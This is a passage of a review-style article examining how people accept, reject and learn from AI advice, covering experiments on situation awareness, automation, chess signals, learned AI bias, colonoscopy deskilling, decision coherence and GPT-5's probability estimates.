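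Psychologists try to separate such explanations with *evidence accumulation models*, which assume that a person gathers evidence for each possible response until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. A person who needs 100 units of evidence and gathers 50 per second will decide in two seconds. If a contradiction makes them more cautious and raises the threshold to 150 units, they will take three seconds. They will also take about three seconds, but without gathering more evidence, if the threshold stays at 100 and confusing information slows them to 33 units per second.

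*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* applies this approach to people accepting or rejecting advice. Evidence for agreeing built up faster than evidence for disagreeing when the advice was congruent, and more slowly when it was incongruent. The rates were about the same for AI and human advice. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes similar work by Strickland and colleagues on aids that warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. But researchers infer these rates from choices and response times, so a high rate does not show that someone could describe the aircraft or the patient correctly.

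Many advice experiments do not measure awareness. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists accuracy, decision time, workload and trust as its measures. Pearson and colleagues recorded accuracy and confidence when people judged whether faces were real. After Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and their knowledge of it. None of these measures shows whether contradictory advice made participants notice something new about a face or an aircraft.

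The procedure can also encourage participants to choose between two answers. After showing participants the recommendation, Kahn and colleagues reminded them of their first identification and asked them to confirm or revise it. Operators at work may have other options, such as waiting for the next radar sweep.

In a direct test, researchers would pause the task after the advice but before the final decision, and ask participants about details the AI had mentioned and details it hadn't. They would need a comparison group that got the same extra time without advice, because people may notice more simply by looking longer.

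### Giving people the AI's evidence

People can return to the evidence only if they have it. In *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2024) tested what difference having evidence makes. Their earlier manuscript, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), reports the method and results in detail.

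Participants without relevant experience acted as the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided in ten scenarios whether a probe should attempt to land. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed route, including one of the probe's speed at each altitude. Some participants first saw the background conditions the AI used, which were the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Some of these participants also had to answer questions about the conditions. After studying the charts, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

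In the first phase, which had 90 participants, the AI was always right. Before participants saw its recommendation, their decisions matched it about 60 to 85 per cent of the time if they had not seen the background conditions, and 80 to 95 per cent if they had. After seeing the recommendation, all the groups agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time on average. A study that recorded only final decisions would have found little difference between people who could judge the landing themselves and people who relied on the AI to correct them.

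The difference mattered in the second phase, in which another 90 people worked with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather. When the AI was wrong, participants who knew more about the conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it. But even the best-informed groups agreed with it in roughly 40 per cent of those cases.

Srivastava and colleagues used agreement with the AI before it revealed its answer as a "crude measure" of shared awareness. In the second phase, they considered 60 per cent agreement ideal because the AI was right that often. But a participant could reach 60 per cent by agreeing with the AI in all six scenarios where it was right and none of the four where it was wrong, which would make all ten decisions correct. Agreeing in two of the six and all four of the others would give the same percentage with only two correct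 decisions.

Some of the improvement may have come from additional, reliable advice rather than from knowledge of the conditions. Participants who saw the conditions judged whether the conditions were risky, and then learned the AI's judgement, which was always correct. The AI's later mistakes about the route were all risky ones, so a participant who had just learned that conditions were risky could reject a recommendation to land without understanding the dust storms or the entry angle.

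The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure awareness for participants who did not see the conditions. They inferred from the better decisions that awareness had improved. The inference is plausible, but it assumes a link between awareness and performance that a separate test could have checked.

A follow-up, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), provides better evidence about awareness of the machine. It compares background information with explanations of the AI's reasoning. Both led to similar agreement on final decisions, but people who saw the background information over-relied on the AI less often and were better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. Both increased mental demand equally. An operator with many tracks to watch may be unable to examine all of the AI's evidence,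 even if doing so would improve her awareness.

### A game in which players ignored most advice

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) tested awareness directly in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*. In their study, 529 people played a game about three diners who repeatedly split a restaurant bill. In each round, a player earned 20 points if everyone ordered the cheap hotdog, 24 if only the player ordered the expensive lobster, and 13.33 if everyone ordered lobster. The other two diners were simulated and tended to copy the player's previous order, so ordering lobster could raise the player's score in one round but lower it in the next.

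When players moved the mouse over the Dining Guru, an AI adviser, it recommended a dish. For some players it worked automatically, while others first had to enter their own estimates of how the other diners would respond. The researchers also varied how many errors it made and whether it showed each dish's expected points as an explanation.

During the second of three games, the researchers hid the display and asked players for five estimates: how often they themselves had cooperated, and how often each of the other two diners had answered a hotdog order with a hotdog and a lobster order with a lobster. Smaller errors meant a higher awareness score.

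Players followed the Guru's recommendations 33 per cent of the time on average. The US Army's announcement, *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), describes this as two-thirds of decisions disagreeing with the AI. But someone who chose between two dishes without seeing the advice would match it about half the time. The researchers therefore probably counted many rounds in which players never consulted the Guru as rounds in which they did not follow it, in which case the figure combines ignoring the Guru with rejecting its advice.

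Players with higher awareness scores followed the Guru's advice more, the opposite of what Schaffer and colleagues had expected. Following it was usually sensible, because players made the best choice 59 per cent of the time, while the Guru did so 78 per cent of the time in its flawless version and 60 per cent in the version with the most errors. The researchers suggest that players who kept track of the game were better able to recognise good advice.

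Automation slightly reduced awareness, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would take an average player from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Errors made players follow the Guru less often when they had to enter their own estimates, but not when the Guru was automatic. Entering the estimates may have made players notice the other diners' behaviour, but it also made the Guru's errors easier to see.

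Explanations did not reliably help. Among players who said they were most familiar with this kind of game, those who saw explanations scored lower on awareness than those who did not. Schaffer and colleagues think the explanations overloaded them. These players also reported trusting the Guru more than other players did, but they followed it less, another case in which trust and reliance diverged.

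The researchers did not record what players intended to order before seeing the advice, so they could not identify when the advice conflicted with a player's intention. The experiment shows how awareness varied with the adviser's design and with players' use of it, but not whether a particular conflict raised or lowered awareness.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The Dining Guru left every decision to the player, but other systems take over more of the work and leave the person mainly to watch for mistakes. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have stopped doing a task themselves lose track of the situation and then struggle to step in when the automation fails. This can happen as soon as the automation takes over, so it differs from a lasting loss of skill.

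Srivastava and colleagues explain it by dividing a decision into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. An AI recommender may observe and orient for the person, who must then decide about a situation they have barely examined. In the air-defence example, the system might collect the radar data, classify the track and recommend a response before the operator looks at the data. She would then have no initial judgement for the AI to contradict, so even a bad recommendation might not produce a conflict.

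Wang and colleagues describe how long periods of routine monitoring cause people to disengage, yet they must suddenly concentrate intensely when a rare hazard appears. Pearson and colleagues link the 2009 crash of Continental Flight 3407 to cockpit automation that made the crew less attentive. One accident cannot show how large this effect is, because crews differ in many other ways, including training and fatigue.

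Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload while the system worked properly, but when it failed, people with more automation performed worse and tended to have lower situational awareness. These problems were most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. For the operator, that would mean a display that recommends firing rather than one that only highlights the track's height and silence.

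Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails and how serious the failures are. Suppose two air-defence systems each handle 1,000 tracks and fail on 20 of them. With the less automated system, the operator responds correctly to 90 per cent of the routine tracks and catches 80 per cent of the failures. With the more automated one, the operator responds correctly to 97 per cent of the routine tracks but catches only 50 per cent of the failures. The additional automation prevents about 69 routine errors but causes the operator to miss 6 more failures. It therefore does more harm than good if a missed failure is more than about 11 times as bad as a routine error. A missed failure could easily be that much worse if the system has labelled an airliner hostile.

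## Judgement after the advice is gone

The out-of-the-loop problem starts while the automation is still running. Advice can also affect decisions people make after it has stopped, whether on the next move of a game or in a clinic months later. Some of these effects help, but the four in the table make unaided work worse.

| Effect | What has changed | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost plan | The person is in a situation they didn't prepare for | Occur soon after following a recommendation |
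| Learned bias | The person has picked up the AI's systematic error | Occur on the kinds of case the AI got wrong, in the same direction |
| Lost skill | The person is less able to do the task | Persist even when the person tries hard |
| Reduced effort | The person searches or thinks less | Fade once the person has a reason to concentrate |

### Chess players who were told the best move

Chess suits the study of lost plans because each move determines which choices come next, and computers play well enough to score the moves. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. In some games, an AI gave an *action signal*, which revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave an *attention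 signal*, which flagged such moments without recommending a move. They also played some games without help.

Action signals improved the flagged move more than attention signals did. But in the moves that followed, players who received action signals made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who received attention signals thought longer about the flagged move and played better afterwards. Players performed better with either kind of signal than with no help, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of being told the best move.

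The researchers' summary for managers gives only one effect size. For expert players, attention signals provided over 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals, while less experienced players benefited less from attention signals. An attention signal is still a substantial hint, because in an ordinary game nobody tells a player which moments are critical. An expert who knows that a position needs careful thought can often find the right move herself.

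Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after action signals the "uncharted waters" effect. A player who chooses a move herself has usually considered the likely replies and what she will do next. If the AI tells her to give up a knight for an attack that begins three moves later, she gets the move without the plan. She is then a knight down in a position she did not intend to reach, and must do the analysis she skipped. This would explain why players both slowed down and made more mistakes.

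Reduced effort could produce the same pattern. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes a participant who "got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating". If the AI names the move a player was already planning, she keeps her plan, so her next moves should suffer only if she stops calculating. The published summary does not separate signals that confirmed a player's intended move from signals that contradicted it, so readers can't tell from it whether players lost their plans or put in less effort.

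### When the best move is too difficult to follow up

The best move can also lead to a position that is simply too hard for the player, however much effort she makes. A chess engine usually evaluates a move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. For a human player, the calculation is:

*value of a move = chance of finding the follow-up × result if found + chance of missing it × result if missed*

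Suppose the engine's move gives a player an 80 per cent chance of winning if she finds a difficult follow-up and a 20 per cent chance if she misses it. A simpler move gives her a 60 per cent chance either way. A player who would find the follow-up 90 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of winning with the engine's move. One who would find it 40 per cent of the time has only a 44 per cent chance, so she should play the simpler move.

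Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested this idea with 20 players and 600 games. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of different ratings would move and how their games would end. Participants took over each game just after one of three moves: a typical human move, the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish, or the move the model predicted would give a player of that strength the best result.

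Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move suited to their level than after Stockfish's move. The difference in win rate was more than 35 percentage points among the weakest players, and there was none among the strongest. The difficulty of the position was enough to produce this gap, since participants took over only after the move and so had no plan for the AI to disrupt and no recommendation that could make them lazy.

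The gap would be much smaller in ordinary games, because the researchers picked positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for the suited move. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, the advantage was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400.

This complicates the definition of under-reliance. A weaker player who rejects Stockfish's move for a simpler one has rejected correct advice by the engine's standard, but she may have chosen the better move for herself. The same could be true of a doctor who rejects the treatment that is best on paper because her hospital can't provide the follow-up care.

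### Copying an AI's mistakes after it is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, looked for learned bias in a simple task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. They first had to show in a practice round that they could do this. They then classified 60 samples with an AI's label displayed above each. The AI was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split between the two colours. The researchers then told participants that the AI was off and had them classify 25 more samples, including five of the kind it had always got wrong.

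The researchers ran three experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 participants, and varied what people knew about the AI's mistakes. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample the AI always misclassified. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
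| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had AI labels | 4% | 6% |

In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning made four times as many of these errors afterwards as people who had never seen its labels. They had picked up the AI's particular mistake. Lost skill or reduced effort would have made them worse on other samples too, but on the mirror-image samples, which had the opposite 60–40 split and which the AI had labelled correctly, they made errors 6 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the group without AI.

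Noticing that the AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough protection. More than 80 per cent of the unwarned participants in the second and third experiments said they had detected errors. In the first experiment, participants given no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent on average, reasonably close to the true 17 per cent. They still often followed its wrong labels.

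Participants acquired the bias to different degrees. If each unwarned participant in the third experiment had made errors with the same 24 per cent probability, the standard deviation of their individual error rates would have been about 19 percentage points. It was 32, so some people must have copied the AI's mistake often and others hardly at all.

Warnings probably help, although the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. In all three experiments, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones after the AI was turned off, but in the first the differences were not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute also conclude that emphasising the error rate protects people more than emphasising accuracy, but the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly at any stage.

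The researchers stress that, once the AI was off in the third experiment, the warned group did not differ significantly from the group without AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either. Its error rate of 15 per cent was exactly halfway between the other two groups' rates, so the result is as compatible with partial protection as with full protection. The warning also made little difference while the AI was on.

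Warned participants did about as well as the others when the AI was right, so the warnings did no visible harm. In the earlier 1,000-case example, a warning made a person reject more right advice than wrong advice. The results differ because Vicente and Matute's participants could check each label by looking at the cells.

Each session in the second and third experiments took about 14 minutes, so they show that people can acquire an AI's bias quickly, but they don't show how long people keep it. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the AI's criteria. This process is useful learning if the criteria are good.

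### Colonoscopy before and after routine use of AI

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. Sánchez describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 per cent of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

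A before-and-after comparison cannot show what the rate would have been if doctors had never used the software. Sánchez notes that the fall could reflect a longer trend, seasonal variation or a change in the patients. For example, if doctors used the software mainly for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients. An unmeasured difference would have to be large to explain all of it. In their data, being 60 or over multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 3.6. An unrecorded characteristic with the same effect could mean detection rates of 36 per cent in patients who had it and 13.5 per cent in those who did not. The share of patients with it would then have to drop from about 66 to 40 per cent to produce the whole fall. A smaller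 change in the patients could still account for part of the fall, and the statistical uncertainty allows for a true fall as small as 1.6 percentage points.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to the software doing part of the work. The researchers' conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, mentions "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", which covers both this and a loss of skill. Testing the doctors on recorded colonoscopies before and after they start using the software could distinguish the two. If they found as many adenomas in the second test as in the first, they would still have the skill and would be using it less in the clinic.

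Other research on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with the software later did better on quality measures when they worked independently. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could have produced the difference. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring for colonoscopy with the software, but improvement while the software is on would not rule out a decline when it is off.

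### Help during the work and learning from it

Randomly assigning who gets AI avoids many of the problems of a before-and-after comparison. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a three-month randomised experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. The AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they used it. In a later task without AI, of the lawyers who had used it, only the senior ones outperformed the control group. The junior lawyers' better drafting therefore did not clearly carry over to their unaided work, although this doesn't mean they had become worse.

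Comparisons between people who choose to use AI and people who don't are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved an average of 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so part of this gap probably existed from the start. The researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change, but it cannot account for every difference between the two groups.

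Computers can also improve unaided performance over the long term. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. At that rate, a player would gain 110 points in ten years, enough to score about 65 per cent against an opponent at her original level. A player who reviews a finished game with a computer has already chosen her own moves, so she can compare her reasoning with the computer's analysis wherever it favours a different move. If she were given the best move during the game, she might never work out what she would have played.

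That difference suggests that a conflict could help people learn, but these studies do not test this directly. The chess signals in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment could confirm or contradict what a player intended. The studies of colonoscopy, lawyers and puzzles examine AI use in general. Vicente and Matute come closest to testing conflict. People without AI classified nearly all of the critical samples correctly, so the AI's wrong labels must usually have contradicted what participants would have concluded alone. But the labels appeared together with the samples, and participants' initial judgements were not recorded. Some participants may have recognised the right answer and then abandoned it, while others may have copied the label without looking closely at the cells.

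In a direct test, researchers would record each person's first answer, show the AI's advice, and later present similar cases without the AI. They could then compare people who had abandoned their own answer for a wrong label with people who had rejected that label. They could also check whether bias lasts longer after the AI wrongly confirms a person's first answer than after it contradicts that answer.

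## Whether the joint decision is coherent

Most of the experiments so far compared people's decisions with a right answer. This tests *correspondence*, which is how well a judgement agrees with the facts. *Coherence* is how consistent a person's beliefs and decisions are with one another, which an observer can check without knowing the right answer. A doctor who puts the chance of a fracture at 80 per cent and the chance of no fracture at 40 per cent has made a mistake whatever a later scan shows, because the two figures must add up to 100. Contradictory advice can make a person's beliefs inconsistent, because someone who changes one belief may keep others that depended on it.

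### Coherence in the automated cockpit

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished between the two standards, and Kathleen Mosier used them to explain how automation has changed flying. Early pilots judged height and distance by eye and sometimes navigated by following railway tracks. These cues could mislead them, so their skill lay in judging the outside world accurately. Pilots of modern airliners get precise readings from their instruments, often in weather that hides the ground, and may have little to compare the readings with except one another. Mosier therefore argues that pilots now achieve correspondence mainly through coherence. They work out where the aircraft is and what it will do next by checking that the instruments, the flight mode and the planned route are consistent.

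A crash near Strasbourg in 1992 shows what can happen when the parts of a decision don't fit together, in this case a number and an autopilot mode. The crew of an Airbus A320 probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same setting, −33, meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would have been only about 880 feet a minute.

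A judgement can be coherent without corresponding to the facts. For example, a pilot's instruments can all be consistent with a perfect landing while a truck is on the runway. An incoherent judgement can also be correct, as when the doctor with the inconsistent estimates correctly diagnoses a fracture.

People can also see coherence where there is none. In flight simulations by Mosier and colleagues, pilots shut down an engine they believed was on fire and afterwards remembered several confirming indicators that had not been there. In another of their studies, pilots who met conflicting information took longer to diagnose the problem and checked more evidence, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate.

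### Three demands on a decision

Coherence requires a person to hold consistent beliefs, act in line with them, and treat like cases alike. Contradictory advice can disrupt any of these.

Suppose a doctor examines a man with a red, swollen leg. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of a skin infection and a 30 per cent chance of a blood clot in a vein. An AI that is right 85 per cent of the time recommends treating it as a clot. By Bayes' rule, her estimates should become 29 per cent for infection and 71 per cent for a clot. If she raises the chance of a clot to 71 per cent but leaves infection at 70 per cent, her probabilities add up to 141 per cent.

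She can keep her beliefs coherent without following Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose she gives two alternatives probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and the AI gives them 15 and 85. If she moves halfway towards the AI on both, she finishes with 42.5 and 57.5, which still add up to 100. Moving the same fraction of the way on every related question keeps her beliefs coherent, provided that both sets of estimates were coherent. Her beliefs become incoherent if she moves only on the question that the AI raised.

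Her actions also have to fit her beliefs. If she thinks a missed clot is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, she should order a scan whenever she puts the chance of a clot above 5 per cent. Suppose advice about another patient persuades her to raise her estimate from 3 to 12 per cent, but she still sends the patient home without a scan. Her decision is then inconsistent with her beliefs, because her new estimate is above the level at which she should order a scan.

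If she then scans the next patient at 12 per cent, in the same circumstances, at least one of the two decisions departs from her own standard. This requirement is the hardest to test because no two patients are identical, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

A doctor can meet all three demands of coherence and still be wrong, for example by believing that every swollen leg is infected and prescribing antibiotics to every patient who has one.

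### Adopting the AI's verdict without its reasons

The doctor with the first patient cannot get an ultrasound scan until after the weekend. The AI gives two reasons for its recommendation: the man's calf is four centimetres thicker than the other, and his leg was in plaster until last week. She accepts the recommendation and prescribes a drug that slows blood clotting.

But she wrote her monitoring plan for her original diagnosis, before she saw the AI's advice, and she leaves it unchanged even though the treatment now follows the AI's diagnosis. A nurse will take the man's temperature and mark the edge of the redness, and he should come back if it spreads. Nobody tells him to watch for bleeding, which is the drug's main risk, or to call an ambulance if he suddenly becomes breathless, which can mean that part of the clot has reached his lungs.

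If the scan confirms a clot, this would count in an experiment as the doctor successfully adopting correct advice. The plan would still not have covered the complications that the new diagnosis made more likely. If the doctor had taken in the AI's reasons, she would have had more cause to revise the plan, because a recent plaster cast is a well-known risk factor for clots.

Some mixing of the two diagnoses is sensible. A 29 per cent chance of infection is a good reason to keep watching the redness, and perhaps to give antibiotics. The doctor's mistake is to leave out the checks that a clot requires, even though she now considers a clot more likely. Most of the experiments described so far recorded a diagnosis or an estimate but no plan for what to do next, so they could not have detected such a mistake. Researchers could look for it by asking participants, after the advice, what they expect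 to happen and what would change their minds.

In Park and colleagues' experiment on everyday dilemmas, participants were least likely to select the adviser that recommended their favoured option for reasons they ranked lower. It received about 30 per cent of selections. These selections show which advisers people preferred, but not what they did with the advice. When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched both their decision and their reasons. They rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one, and in 38 per cent of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

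A preference for shared reasons makes sense if the adviser will face other cases, because agreement on one verdict is weak evidence of agreement on the next. For example, a doctor and an AI may both diagnose a clot, the doctor because the patient recently had a plaster cast and the AI because the patient's calf is swollen. They will disagree about the next patient who has a swollen calf but no recent cast. The doctor could not have learned this from the first case, and Park and colleagues cite research in which agreeing with an AI's judgement made people scrutinise its reasoning less.

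### When judging the advice changes what follows

A person's later decisions may also depend on whether they were asked to judge the advice. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, had 192 people play the part of image analysts. For each of 21 images, participants saw objects that an AI had supposedly identified and counted. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI, while the other only acknowledged its advice. After waiting 5 to 35 seconds, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future. The researchers counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate.

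Participants who had judged the advice first were more willing to delegate at six of the seven waiting times. The difference was largest at five seconds. In the group that judged the advice, the figures fit together as follows:

*chance of delegating = chance of agreeing × chance of delegating after agreeing + chance of disagreeing × chance of delegating after disagreeing*

*0.710 × 0.597 + 0.290 × 0.139 = 0.464*

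This is the *law of total probability*. Out of 1,000 such ratings, 710 would follow agreement, and 424 of those would count as delegating. The other 290 would follow disagreement, and 40 of those would count as delegating, for a total of 464 delegating ratings. The law always holds within one group because it only adds up two parts of a whole.

The figure was 0.412 in the group that did not judge the advice. Humr and Canan call the difference a violation of total probability. That description assumes this group silently agreed and disagreed with the advice in the same proportions as the group that judged it, and then delegated at the same rates.

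They explain the difference with *quantum probability*, which borrows the mathematics of quantum physics without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In an ordinary model, a participant who has seen the advice already agrees or disagrees with it, and the question only brings this out. In a quantum model, the participant may have no settled view until the question creates one. The two routes to delegating, through agreement and through disagreement, can then reinforce or partly cancel each other, as waves do. The simplest version adds a term for this interference:

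*chance of delegating without being asked = 0.424 + 0.040 + 2 × √(0.424 × 0.040) × cos θ*

The angle θ determines whether the routes reinforce or cancel each other. Setting cos θ to −0.2 gives 0.412, the figure for the group that was not asked. At 20 seconds, where the difference was half a point in the opposite direction, cos θ would have to be about 0.01. Because θ can take any value, the model can fit almost any small difference, and the fit alone is no evidence for the theory. The simplest version also requires the chances of delegating after agreeing and after disagreeing to add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.74. Humr and Canan therefore tried larger models, and finally one that mixes quantum and ordinary probability. They found the ratings at the shorter waiting times hard to fit.

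The differences may be due to chance. Humr and Canan report gaps of between 0.5 and 5.2 percentage points. With 192 people rating 21 images each across 14 combinations of group and waiting time, each percentage is based on about 288 ratings. If all the ratings were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the gap at five seconds, and about 3 points for the average gap across all seven waiting times, which is 2.6 points. The true margins are probably wider, because ratings by the same person tend to be similar.

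The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. Humr and Canan chose 75 because earlier studies had found that people trust a machine once it performs correctly 70 to 80 per cent of the time. But their 75 is a rating of a person's willingness to use a machine, not a measure of the machine's accuracy. The researchers found larger gaps with cut-offs of 50 and 60, so they did not pick 75 to exaggerate the effect.

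If the effect is real, a simpler explanation is that being asked changes people's minds. Someone who has to give a verdict may look at the image more closely, or feel committed to an AI they have just endorsed. At five seconds, the gap would disappear if 60 per cent of the second group silently agreed with the AI, compared with the 71 per cent who agreed when asked. Humr and Canan acknowledge that an ordinary model fits if the probabilities differ between the groups, but object that their data cannot then test it. That limitation of the experiment doesn't favour the quantum explanation. Asking the second group afterwards whether they had agreed would give a rough estimate of the share who silently did.

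The experiment cannot show that any participant held contradictory beliefs, because each group had different people in it. At most, it shows that a procedural detail led people to treat similar cases differently. Their judgements also matched the facts poorly. Participants agreed with 62 to 86 per cent of the advice, depending on the waiting time, although the researchers had set the AI to be right only 48 per cent of the time.

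### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The MUFASA project tested more directly whether people treat like cases alike. Researchers recorded how 16 air traffic controllers kept simulated aircraft apart, and later had them work with a decision aid that suggested solutions. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own solutions, and half were different but workable solutions by colleagues (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015, *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*). The controllers did not know this. They accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8 per cent), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

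The controllers may have been inconsistent. Suppose a controller has two ways of solving a problem and uses the favourite 86 per cent of the time. Two attempts at the same problem will then differ 24 per cent of the time, so a fairly small inconsistency could produce all of the rejections. But this assumes that controllers reject every solution they would not have chosen that day. If they accept half of those solutions because they work, two attempts would have to differ nearly 48 per cent of the time to produce as many rejections, which is close to choosing between the two ways at random.

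In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested how consistent controllers are by having five experienced controllers and nine trainees solve the same problem four times, hidden among other scenarios. Two aircraft were on paths that crossed at a right angle and would come too close after 104 seconds. Ten of the 14 participants solved the problem the same way all four times. If participants had been choosing nearly at random between two solutions, only about two would have done so.

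However, the result depends on what counts as acting the same way. Westin and colleagues found that eight participants turned one aircraft twice and the other aircraft twice, which looks completely inconsistent. But eight participants, including at least one from that group, produced the same traffic pattern every time, with the same aircraft passing behind the other. The ten consistent participants each matched at least one of four such descriptions, and allowing more descriptions makes a match by chance more likely.

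The choice of description affects how a replay looks to the controller. A controller who always wants aircraft B to pass behind aircraft A can turn either one. If the decision aid suggests turning B when the controller was about to turn A, the suggestion will look like a disagreement even though both moves serve the same plan.

Inconsistency therefore probably explains only some of the rejections. Controllers might also dislike advice from machines, or any outside advice. Westin and colleagues gave the experienced controllers suggestions that supposedly came from either a human controller or automation. The source made little difference to their behaviour in the simulation, although they rated the human source more favourably in questionnaires. The experiment had usable data from only four people, so it could have missed a substantial effect. Participants also knew that a suggestion would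 always solve the problem but might not be the best solution, and the researchers encouraged them to look for better ones. Some who rejected their own earlier solution may have improved on it.

Even the advantage of replays over colleagues' solutions is somewhat uncertain. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainees also accepted their own solutions more often, by a similar margin, but the difference was not statistically significant. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, argues that people may reject an automated system because its reasoning differs from theirs, not only because they can't see that reasoning. A replay of a controller's solution reproduces the manoeuvre but not the thinking that led to it, so it might not seem familiar.

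The experiments matter for interpreting any count of disagreements between people and AI, because some disagreements come from the person's own inconsistency. A radiologist who changes her reading of the same image one time in ten would disagree with a perfect copy of herself equally often. She will also disagree with an AI about some images on which she would have agreed with it on another day. An AI that always gives the same answer for the same image could help her treat like cases alike, but if that answer is wrong, it would also make her mistakes more uniform.

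### GPT-5's probabilities

Language models can be more coherent than the people they advise. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had each estimated 78 probabilities shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The questions included how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio, and how likely he was to win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5 in 553 separate runs, each time giving it a different participant's age, gender, education and home state and telling it to answer as if the result was not yet known.

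| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated more likely than A or than B | 58.5% of judgements | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated less likely than A or than B | 57.5% of judgements | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% when adding the two candidates' chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

The error in the first row is the *conjunction fallacy*. Biden couldn't win both Ohio and Missouri without winning Missouri, so the pair can't be more likely than Missouri alone. People often rated a pair as more likely than either of its parts, but GPT-5 almost never did.

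Part of the difference may be random variation in people's answers. Someone who thinks two outcomes are about equally likely may put one at 30 per cent and the other at 33 a few minutes later, and this can count as a fallacy even if their reasoning was sound. GPT-5 also had the advantage of seeing its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came together at the start. Once it had given Donald Trump's chances in Ohio, it could subtract them from 100 to get Biden's. The human participants answered these questions in the same block and still contradicted themselves, but the researchers did not test GPT-5 with a shorter or longer memory.

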